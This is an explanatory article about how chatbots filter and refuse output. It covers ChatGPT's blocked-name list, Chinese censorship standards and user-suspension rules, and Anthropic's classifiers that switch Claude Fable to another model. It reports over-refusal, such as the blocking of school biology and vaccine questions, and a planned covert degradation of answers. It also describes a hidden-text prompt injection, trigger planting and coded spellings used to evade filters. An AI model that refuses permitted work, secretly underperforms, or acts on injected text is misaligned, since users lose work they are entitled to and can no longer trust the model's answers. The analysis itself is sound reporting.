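A filter of this kind matches the letters of a name and ignores the words around it. In the sentence "David Mayer taught theatre in Manchester", the last four words show which David Mayer the writer means, but the filter would react the same way to any pupil, dentist or fictional character with that name. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds if not thousands of people share it.

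One of them, Professor David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already suffered from this kind of mistake because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias. Mayer's family told The New York Times that the confusion had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence, and that the trouble lasted until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether the ChatGPT block was related to him.

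A name filter affects more people by mistake when the name is common. A block on "Jonathan Zittrain" will seldom affect anyone but the Harvard professor, whereas "David Mayer" and "Brian Hood" are ordinary names. To make fewer mistakes, the filter would have to work out from the surrounding text whom the reply was about. That takes a model or a classifier, which can also be wrong, and some text, such as the question "Who is David Mayer?", doesn't contain the answer. After OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT responded to that question by saying that the name was relatively common and asking for more context, according to Entrepreneur.

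Exact matching also misses much of the harm it is supposed to prevent. A false story about a law professor does the same damage if the reply identifies the professor by university and job title rather than by name. The filter also worked only inside the ChatGPT app, so it couldn't stop other products built on OpenAI's models from repeating a false claim. *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) recounts that when ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley, a professor at George Washington University, the Washington Post found that Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeated it.

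A name filter doesn't remove anything from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that information suppressed in a model's output can remain in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can still affect what the model writes. This matters most to people who have asked a company to erase their data, because the filter only stops one app from mentioning them.

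### Why these names

OpenAI told Zittrain that its general reasons for omitting a name were privacy requests and false statements that the model kept producing. It would not discuss any individual case except his, so the reasons given for most of the other names are inferred from what was publicly known about each person.

| Name | What is known | Why it was probably on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Zittrain | OpenAI checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors around 2023 and found fabrications | Confirmed by OpenAI |
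| David Mayer | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name for privacy protection by mistake | Confirmed as an error, but OpenAI did not say what caused it |
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT falsely said that this Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, and Hood threatened to sue | Inferred, with strong support from the dates |
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented the harassment claim, and Turley wrote about it in April 2023 | Inferred |
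| Guido Scorza | This Italian data-protection regulator publicised requests that ChatGPT stop using his personal data | Inferred |
| David Faber | Reporters assumed that this was the CNBC news anchor, but found no complaint | Unknown |

Hood's name was probably the first to stop ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT had made false statements about his role in the bribery affair, in which he was the whistleblower. According to Ars Technica, Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and the company agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica noticed in mid-2023 that ChatGPT could not handle the name, and wrote that the agreement was "possibly" the origin of the filter.

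Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica's explanation was the same speculation as everyone else's, despite the headline "we know why". The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter's origin was certain and that OpenAI had not disputed it. OpenAI was hardly answering anyone at the time, so its silence proves little. But two weeks later it told Zittrain that the filter was a patch from early 2023, intended partly to prevent persistent false statements, so Edwards was apparently right about the date and the general motive. The reasons for blocking the names Turley, Scorza and Faber are still guesses.

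Lawsuits alone do not explain the list. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT replied normally when Ars Technica tried his name. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. 404 Media also considered whether the cause was the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain, but the names of other writers cited in the case caused no error.

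If the filter did begin with Hood, it went well beyond what OpenAI had agreed to. Hood had complained about false statements, but blocking his name also suppressed true ones, including that he had exposed the bribery.

The case for such a crude tool is that it works almost every time. Zittrain argues that only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word, because a model's output is so unpredictable. Training a model to be careful about Hood would have made the false story rarer without ruling it out, and OpenAI had 28 days. Techdirt thinks that OpenAI chose the cheapest way to get rid of nuisance legal threats, and that the responsibility should fall on users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That seems too easy on OpenAI. A person can lose a job or a friendship over a false accusation that nobody published, and may never learn where it came from.

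Microsoft began relaxing Bing Chat's five-turn cap within days, but OpenAI's patch was still mostly unchanged after more than a year and a half, when the company told Zittrain that something more refined was on its to-do list.

### When someone else's text stops the chat

The filter ended the chat when a blocked name appeared in ChatGPT's reply, wherever the name had come from. If a user asked for a summary of a web page that mentioned Jonathan Turley, the summary would probably mention him too, and the chat would end. Ars Technica pointed out that ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about the site's article on the filter.

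Someone could also use one of these names to stop ChatGPT on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in barely noticeable lettering to an image of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user wanting help with the problem would have had no idea why. Ars Technica noted that website owners could also add one of the names to their pages to keep ChatGPT from processing them.

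Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Someone hides text in material that a model will read, to change what the model does. Usually the hidden text has to get the model to follow an instruction, which a well-trained model may refuse to do. In this case the model only had to repeat two words, and a better-trained model would have been just as vulnerable, because the model did not control whether the reply stopped.

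Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, warned that others could use the filter maliciously, and attributed the filter to OpenAI cutting corners on its legal duties. The possible damage was fairly small because Goodside's test was a demonstration, the list of names was short, and companies using OpenAI's models through the API were not affected. The weakness is more serious in filters with longer lists of topics, particularly those that also read files and search results.

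### What people made of the silence

The error message looked like a malfunction and gave no reason. Asking ChatGPT did not help, because the filter was outside the model, which had no information about it. Before the fix, ChatGPT denied having restrictions on specific names, apart from cases involving privacy or copyright. Afterwards it suggested to The Independent (*ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*) that the cause might have been "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". It told The New York Times that it wasn't sure what had happened, which was the only one of these answers it had any basis for.

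One explanation, from the LessWrong discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, was that the name was a "glitch token", a fragment of text that a model handles badly because of a quirk in its training. But the same models wrote the name without trouble through the API, which counts against this explanation. Other people suspected a request under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which lets people ask companies to delete their data.

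The most popular theory concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, which has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum. A post on OpenAI's forum, *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, argued that the company had hurried to stop ChatGPT from confusing an influential person with a terrorist. But Rothschild told the Guardian that he had made no request, and ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", a name that a block meant to protect him would probably have covered.

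The suspicious users were partly right. OpenAI had an undisclosed list of names, and had probably added some of them because of complaints. But the users were wrong about the name that started the discussion, which OpenAI says was on the list by mistake. Even if that explanation was true, it was easy to doubt because OpenAI's first statement had been vague and five other names were still blocked.

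The people on the list knew no more than users did about why their names stopped ChatGPT's replies. Zittrain had never asked OpenAI to leave him out. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), Turley complains that such systems can make people disappear "with little recourse or response". The block on his name is harder to defend than the one on Zittrain's, because ChatGPT first spread a false accusation about Turley and then could not write that it was false.

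Zittrain wants companies to disclose such interventions, and cites Harvard's Lumen database as a model. Lumen records changes to Google's search results made in response to legal demands. It covers copyright and some other matters but not yet privacy, where disclosure is harder because a public list of people who have asked for privacy would defeat the purpose of asking. That is a good reason not to publish the list, but it doesn't justify an unexplained error. Anyone could already find out whether a name was on the list by typing it, so a message saying that ChatGPT does not write about that name would have revealed nothing more.

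When the filter caught the name, the app could have withheld that reply instead of closing the chat, and let the user continue as after an ordinary refusal. It could also have left out the name and kept the rest of the reply, much as in the partial answers OpenAI later trained its models to give.

### Whether the filter still exists

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still has such a filter in 2026. ChatGPT still blocked the name "Jonathan Turley" in April 2025, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025). Researchers at the conservative advocacy group repeatedly asked who Turley was and got the reply "I'm unable to produce a response". The group saw this as political censorship because ChatGPT answered at length about Nina Jankowicz, who opposes Turley in debates over free speech. That comparison is weak evidence of bias, since ChatGPT answered questions about almost everyone and the other blocked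 names have no obvious politics in common.

ChatGPT still treats some requests differently because of the name in them. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that in July 2026 it was refusing to imitate the styles of famous authors, living and dead. That restriction depends on what the user wants done with the name, so it isn't evidence that the old filter survives.

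## Chinese chatbots and the rules on suspending users

OpenAI decided for itself which names to block. Chinese companies have less freedom because the state holds them responsible for what their chatbots write about politics, and official standards specify how to treat users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. China's first general rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require any model open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026).

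### Ernie Bot's change of subject

The search company Baidu let invited users try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August. Reporters soon asked it about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and about President Xi Jinping. Ernie Bot gave the official position on some political subjects, such as the status of Taiwan. On others it only suggested a different topic. After some questions it closed the chat, and the reporter had to start a new one.

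Bing Chat did much the same that year, but Ernie Bot's forbidden subjects were easier to guess because Tiananmen has been a dangerous subject on the Chinese internet since it began. The reporters picked questions they expected Ernie Bot to avoid, so their accounts show which subjects could end a chat, but not how often this happened to ordinary users.

### The answers DeepSeek erased

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company's app showed users both the reasoning and the answer. That month the Guardian reported on a user in Mexico who had asked whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The model began a frank answer, but then a stock message replaced the text, suggesting a chat about maths, coding and logic instead. WIRED saw the same thing happen when it asked how the Chinese authorities treat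 journalists who report on sensitive topics.

A filter on the output probably caused this, like the one that stopped ChatGPT at the name "David Mayer". But DeepSeek's app refused without ending the conversation, so the user could ask something else in the same thread. The refusal was unusually revealing because it came after much of the answer had appeared, and anyone watching the screen had seen what the model could write and roughly where the filter was triggered.

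Answers were still disappearing in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) tested nine models, four of them Chinese, with Spanish and Chinese questions about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then disappeared. In one test, the researchers wrote to DeepSeek in Spanish, asking if Chinese social networks such as Weibo take down feminist content or close the accounts that post it. They saved its visible reasoning after a few seconds. By then DeepSeek had called the question sensitive, found 29 search results and opened five pages, including two Chinese-language reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism".

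### Telling a filter from training

A chatbot may avoid a topic because the company trained the model to avoid it, which makes the avoidance part of the model's weights, or because a filter in the company's app blocks text the model is able to produce. With most commercial chatbots, outsiders can only guess which it is. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without DeepSeek's app and ask it the same question.

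| In the company's app | Same weights run elsewhere | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| An answer appears and then vanishes | Full answer | A filter on the app |
| A refusal before any text appears | Full answer | A filter or the app's system prompt |
| A refusal or the official line | The same | Training |

WIRED made this comparison for R1 in January 2025. On a copy hosted by Together AI, an American company, the sudden deletions stopped, but some answers still kept to the Chinese government's position, so R1 had both kinds of restriction. The East Asia Forum article that IANS summarises also found that censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's models privately.

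The comparison can mislead because a model's answers vary between attempts, so a single refusal proves little, and because the host may add its own system prompt or filter. The small "R1" versions that fit on a laptop are also different models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. If one of them refuses, the refusal may come from the original model's training.

When a foreign company downloads a Chinese model's weights and builds its own product, the product keeps the model's trained avoidance of sensitive topics but not the developer's filter. The company's customers may never learn that the product is based on a Chinese model. Further training can weaken the avoidance. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity trained R1 further for this purpose and released the result as "R1 1776".

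Chinese standards give companies a reason to control what the model itself writes as well as filter it in the app. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. The sample must be the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company whose model wrote freely about Tiananmen could not rely on its app's filter to pass. The document also forbids training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, so a model may say nothing about an event partly because its training data contained little about it.

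### How often the models refuse

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five models from American companies, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, and the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions.

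The Chinese models may refuse simply because they learned from censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu partly tested this by asking questions in both Chinese and English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. This points to deliberate choices by the companies, but it doesn't rule out the influence of the training data, because a model asked in English still draws on the Chinese text it was trained on.

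IANS gives a much higher figure for R1, which "refused or deflected" about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. The two results are compatible because the higher one counts evasive answers as well as refusals, and any such percentage depends heavily on how provocative the questions are. Neither result measures how often a person in China who uses DeepSeek for homework or recipes gets a refusal.

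Refusal rates also don't count answers that are fluent but one-sided. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave a balanced answer in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Users are less likely to notice that something is missing when a model confidently repeats government policy than when it refuses to answer.

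### Three in a row or five in a day

The 2024 document also contains the best-known Chinese provision on persistent users. TC260 requires companies to check users' messages using keywords, classifiers and other means. If a user enters "illegal or unhealthy information" three times in a row, or five times in one day, the company must take "measures such as suspending the provision of services". It must do the same if a user is obviously trying to make the model produce such material, regardless of the number of attempts.

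The daily count of flagged messages applies to the user rather than to a single chat. Someone who opens a new chat after two flagged messages starts with an empty context, but the count presumably stays at two. A user who keeps rewording a refused request can therefore get closer to suspension with each attempt.

The document sets no length for suspensions. They have to follow "the law and the contract", so they depend largely on each company's terms of service. Suspension is only one example of a suitable measure. The binding rules of 2023 list several measures for users who break the law with a chatbot, from warning them to ending their service.

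It is also unclear when a question counts as prohibited information. The category covers 29 risks. Some are political, such as inciting subversion or harming "the image of the state". Others, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would also be on a Western company's list, and several are commercial or personal, such as copyright infringement and defamation. A keyword check may flag a student's question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, even though asking it doesn't incite anything. TC260 recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of eight risks grouped under violations of socialist core values.

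The document prescribes a refusal for a single bad request. The company must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out prohibited material, and must answer all others normally. It has to prove that it does this using two banks of test questions. The first holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The second holds at least 500 questions it should not refuse, and the model may refuse at most 5% of those sampled. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

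The Chinese rules penalise needless refusals as well as failures to refuse. No such rule applied to Bing Chat. But companies write the test questions themselves, which weakens the limit on needless refusals. In the bank of questions a model should answer, a company can include a harmless one about the Communist Party's founding and leave out anything difficult. A model that refused a third of Pan and Xu's questions could still pass both tests.

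Together, these clauses describe a graded response, in which a company refuses a single bad request and suspends a user who makes a series of them. None of the clauses calls for closing a conversation or erasing an answer. Baidu's closed chats and DeepSeek's deletions seem to have been the companies' own ways of keeping prohibited text off the screen.

Suspending users only after several flags makes accidental suspensions much rarer, at least for most people. In this illustration with invented figures, the earlier check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, so it had a 9.5% chance of ending a harmless 20-message chat at the first flag. If the company waits for three flags in a row or five in a day before suspending a user, the chance that those 20 messages lead to a suspension is about two in a million.

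The result is very different for someone whose work is close to a listed topic. If the check flags 20% of a historian's messages, the chance of at least five flags in 20 messages is 37%, before counting runs of three flags. The historian also loses more than a Bing user did, because a suspension closes the whole service, not just one thread.

### The standard of 2025

The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adopted most of these requirements and came into force on 1 November 2025. Baidu helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

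The new standard drops the fixed limits of three and five violations. A company must still check what users enter, but it now sets its own limits for repeated violations and must announce them to users, along with a warning that it may suspend the service. Assessors check that the company has such a rule and has made it public. The clause also no longer includes the separate trigger for users who are obviously trying to obtain prohibited material.

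"Three in a row or five in a day" is therefore no longer the current Chinese rule, although a company may keep those numbers. The change benefits users because, unlike Microsoft and OpenAI in the earlier cases, a Chinese company must tell them in advance that repeated violations lead to suspension, and how many it tolerates. The clause doesn't require the company to publish its keywords, tell a user which message it counted, or report how many people it suspends.

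It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but regulators use it when companies register their services, so ignoring it would be risky. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

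### When a user is in crisis

Separate rules cover chatbots that act as companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures don't cover question-answering tools, work assistants or customer service unless they involve such a relationship.

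The published draft and final text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules differ on whether the chatbot should continue the conversation. The draft is in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), and a law firm has translated the final version into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Situation | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
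|---|---|---|
| The user speaks plainly of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| A serious safety risk | If the risk lies with a user, the company restricts, suspends or ends that user's service and informs the authorities | If the risk lies with the service, the company restricts functions or suspends the service, and keeps records |

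When a user is in extreme distress but not in immediate danger, the final text requires the chatbot to respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. The article on crises does not require the company to end the chat. The draft's wording on risky users might have allowed a company to cut off a suicidal person as a safety hazard, but the final text can no longer be read that way. Laws elsewhere also mostly require a referral to help.

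The duty to call in a human was probably the hardest part of the draft to carry out, since a service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours. Without it, a company can meet much of its duty with automatic messages and a notification. The notification depends on the details users give when they register, and it could put some of them at risk, for example if they are afraid of their emergency contact.

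The measures also require the company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice command or keyword. The company may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving, and it must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

The largest shutdowns came when companies tried to comply with the rules. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how ByteDance and Alibaba gave about ten days' notice before shutting down the personas that users had built on Doubao and Qwen, which have about 345 million and 166 million monthly users. Tencent had already done the same on Yuanbao on 30 June. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years, and some parents were relieved.

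The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but they don't ban companions for adults. They also forbid companies to induce emotional dependence in anyone. Just Security criticises the wording as murky, especially the phrase "sustained emotional interaction", and notes that all three companies removed the personas and kept the general assistant. Smaller companion apps kept operating, and ByteDance sent Doubao's users to a companion app of its own. People who moved there lost the persona they were attached to, but they continued the habit the rule was meant to discourage.

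### What the regulator wants and what critics object to

Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports the regulator as saying that the measures on human-like services will promote healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, presents them as a way to curb emotional dependency. The 2025 security standard gives the more general reason that generative AI has brought many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline.

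Much of this would be normal in any country. Critics object that the list includes harm to the state's image alongside incitement to violence and theft of trade secrets, so a company has to treat criticism of the government as a safety problem. Requiring several flags before suspending a user is sensible, but it doesn't fix the problem of a category that includes legitimate questions.

The East Asia Forum article also argues that political control has an economic cost, which it calls a "stability tax" on Chinese AI. It says many governments and users abroad distrust the models even though they are cheap and capable. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) disagrees about the effect, pointing out that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete globally. ChinaFile seems to be right about adoption so far, probably because programmers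 looking for cheap coding tools rarely ask about topics such as Tiananmen, but this doesn't help people in China who want to ask about them.

### Coded wording

Chinese internet users have long evaded keyword filters with nicknames, words that sound alike and invented dates, such as "May 35th" for 4 June. Some have done the same with chatbots. In early 2025, users reported that DeepSeek's app did not remove an answer about Tiananmen when the model wrote it in unusual spelling. Such tricks get past filters that match words. Variations on a blocked name worked in ChatGPT for the same reason. They should work less well against a model trained to avoid a topic, because it responds to the meaning.

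There are no good figures on how many people do this or how often it works. Companies adapt, and the 2024 document recommends updating the keyword library at least once a week. Once a code becomes well known, it also becomes risky for people who use the words innocently. Winnie the Pooh has been a mocking nickname for Xi for years, and CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has "no tolerance" for the bear. If the model reacts to the name alone, it will also refuse a parent who asks for a bedtime story about Pooh.

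## Claude's biology and cybersecurity filters: from paused chats to a change of model

Anthropic's strictest filters concern weapons, whereas the Chinese filters mostly concern political speech. Since 2025, Anthropic has changed what its strictest filters catch and what happens to the user afterwards.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections to keep it from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same kind of protection that September. When a filter detected something, the app paused the chat. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* tells users that they can edit the message and try again, or continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model with different safety measures. The pause didn't end the conversation or erase its history, but users couldn't continue with the model they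 had chosen until they edited the message.

Some of the triggers that Anthropic lists there have nothing to do with weapons. The filters were sensitive to anything that looked like a coded message, including the long strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code, so a programmer who pasted in a record of recent changes might trigger a filter meant for topics such as nerve gas. Long, complicated system prompts could also set off the filters.

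Companies that used Sonnet 4.5 in their own software got an error instead of a paused chat. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises them to write code that detects a blocked request and automatically sends it to Sonnet 4. Anthropic later built this kind of fallback into its own apps.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should allow and block. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. If the rules change, the company can rewrite the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

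Anthropic has published two papers on the method. For the first, from January 2025, its researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The second paper, from January 2026, describes a version that uses less computing power, in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier check. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it.

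Both refusal rates are averages over all users, and the rate for people who ask about pathogens must be much higher.

A user called pell reported a paused chat in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. When pell asked Opus 4.7, a model from 2026, how it would develop a vaccine against hantavirus, a "Chat paused" notice appeared instead of an answer. It included an admission that the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and an offer to continue with Sonnet 4. In a new session, pell got an answer to a question about the virus itself, but the vaccine question paused the chat again. A second user reported the same result for one particular hantavirus, and a third reported it after asking Sonnet 4.6 to predict how the disease might spread in the United States.

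Three reports are too few to tell how often this happened. But the vaccine question stopped the chat repeatedly and for different people, so it was not a random error. Anthropic had said that the Sonnet 4.5 filters were not meant to block general scientific discussion, and a one-line question about vaccines seems to fit that description. One commenter pointed out that researchers discuss vaccine design openly in their papers. Another, altairprime, defended the filter, arguing that nobody can tell an amateur disease researcher from a would-be bioterrorist without an interview.

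### How the fallback works

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for the general public. Only selected partners received Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Anthropic considered the model too useful to attackers to release without protections, and no longer thought that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It therefore gave Fable much broader filters but made their effect milder. When a filter was triggered, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

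Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document on the model's tests and safeguards, describe the process. In the apps it works like this:

1. The user sends a message, and classifiers check everything that Fable reads to answer it. This includes Claude's memory of the user, uploaded files, web search results and material from connected services.
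2. For cybersecurity, the check has two stages. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. If something looks suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two verdicts together decide whether to block it.
3. If a classifier blocks the request, Fable stops, sometimes partway through its reply, and the system sends the same request to an Opus model in the same conversation.
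4. The app shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.
5. Opus goes on answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again.

At launch, the triggers were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's output to train a competing model). The biology category covered nearly the whole subject, and for the first two months almost any mention of it could trigger the filter.

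Switching back to Fable may not work, because the request that triggered the filter is still in the conversation. The classifiers check it again along with the user's next message, and may block that one too. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back. A user who doesn't know that the earlier message is the cause may conclude that Fable now refuses to discuss anything.

Because the classifiers check everything Fable reads, users can also lose Fable over text they did not write. A web page about toxins could trigger the classifiers if it turned up in a search. ChatGPT's name filter had the same weakness, and someone could presumably exploit the classifiers too by planting trigger words on a page. In the apps, though, the user would only get a weaker answer.

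Users can turn off the automatic switch to another model. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, much as it did in 2025, and the user can either edit the message and stay with Fable or manually send it to a weaker model. If the fallback model's filters also block the request, the user's only option is to edit the message.

What happens after the classifier blocks a request depends on the product. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to another model, whose answer may be slightly worse. According to the system card, some other Claude products also switch automatically and give the user no way to change this. In the API, a blocked request fails and returns a reason instead of an answer, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

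### The restriction that users could not see

Fable had a fourth filter, which Anthropic described only in the system card, not in its launch announcement. It covered requests about building advanced AI models, such as designing the chips or software for training them. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as risky as its own but less well protected.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording. Under that wording, Fable would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

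Researchers objected strongly. In the Interconnects piece, a writer who builds AI models accepted the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned AI". The piece also argues that the measure looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety measure.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests went visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement to WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and a longer explanation from the company's developer account. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower,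 and Anthropic said this had let it ship quickly "with very few false positives". Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

The explanation is plausible, because a company that shows its blocks can make up for the probing by blocking a wide area around what it wants to stop. A hidden filter keeps attackers from learning anything, but it also keeps honest users from learning that it has misjudged their requests. When Bing abruptly ended a chat, users at least knew that something had happened. With a hidden filter, a researcher might follow bad advice for a week, or publish a comparison of models in which Claude had been held back, and would have no reason to complain because nothing seemed wrong. Few false positives would be reported, however many there were.

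### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Based on early data, Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The figure counts all fallbacks, whether justified or not, so it isn't an error rate. It also averages over people who do very different work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of sessions involve biology and nearly all of those trigger a fallback. The overall figure could still be below 5%, while a biologist would be switched from Fable to another model in almost every session. Anthropic later confirmed that the part about biologists was roughly true, writing in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

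The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the second classifier paper, because the first is a share of sessions, which can contain many messages, and the second is a share of individual exchanges. The filters also had different targets. Still, the newer ones clearly flag much more. The change from pausing chats to switching models probably made this possible, since a company can hardly pause every chat that mentions a cell but can pass the question to another good model.

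### The exam questions and the benchmarks

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published under a pseudonym, tested the filter from outside by sending questions one at a time to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the filter blocked Fable 5 on 43.

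| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy-storing chemical after hard exercise.

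The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the author picked. The author expected the filter to block some virology questions, and without that subject the rate is 30% (32 of 105). The author emphasises that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, this could be luck. If the filter blocked both subjects at the same rate, a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten. The evidence that the filter blocks most school biology questions is much stronger. It blocked all 15, so even allowing for the small sample, it probably blocks at least three-quarters of such questions, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of the launch.

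The author ran the test through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The version or the settings may have prevented the fallback, but the cause is unclear. The message read that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", although the question was about giraffes. The author warns that when one program directs several copies of Claude, a single error of this kind can halt the whole job. In automated work, a filter that was meant to be gentler can therefore have nearly the same effect as ending the conversation.

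Companies that test AI models ran into the same filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. The pseudonymous author had found no blocks on computer security questions, but those were textbook questions, and Anthropic's filter is aimed at practical hacking.

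Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

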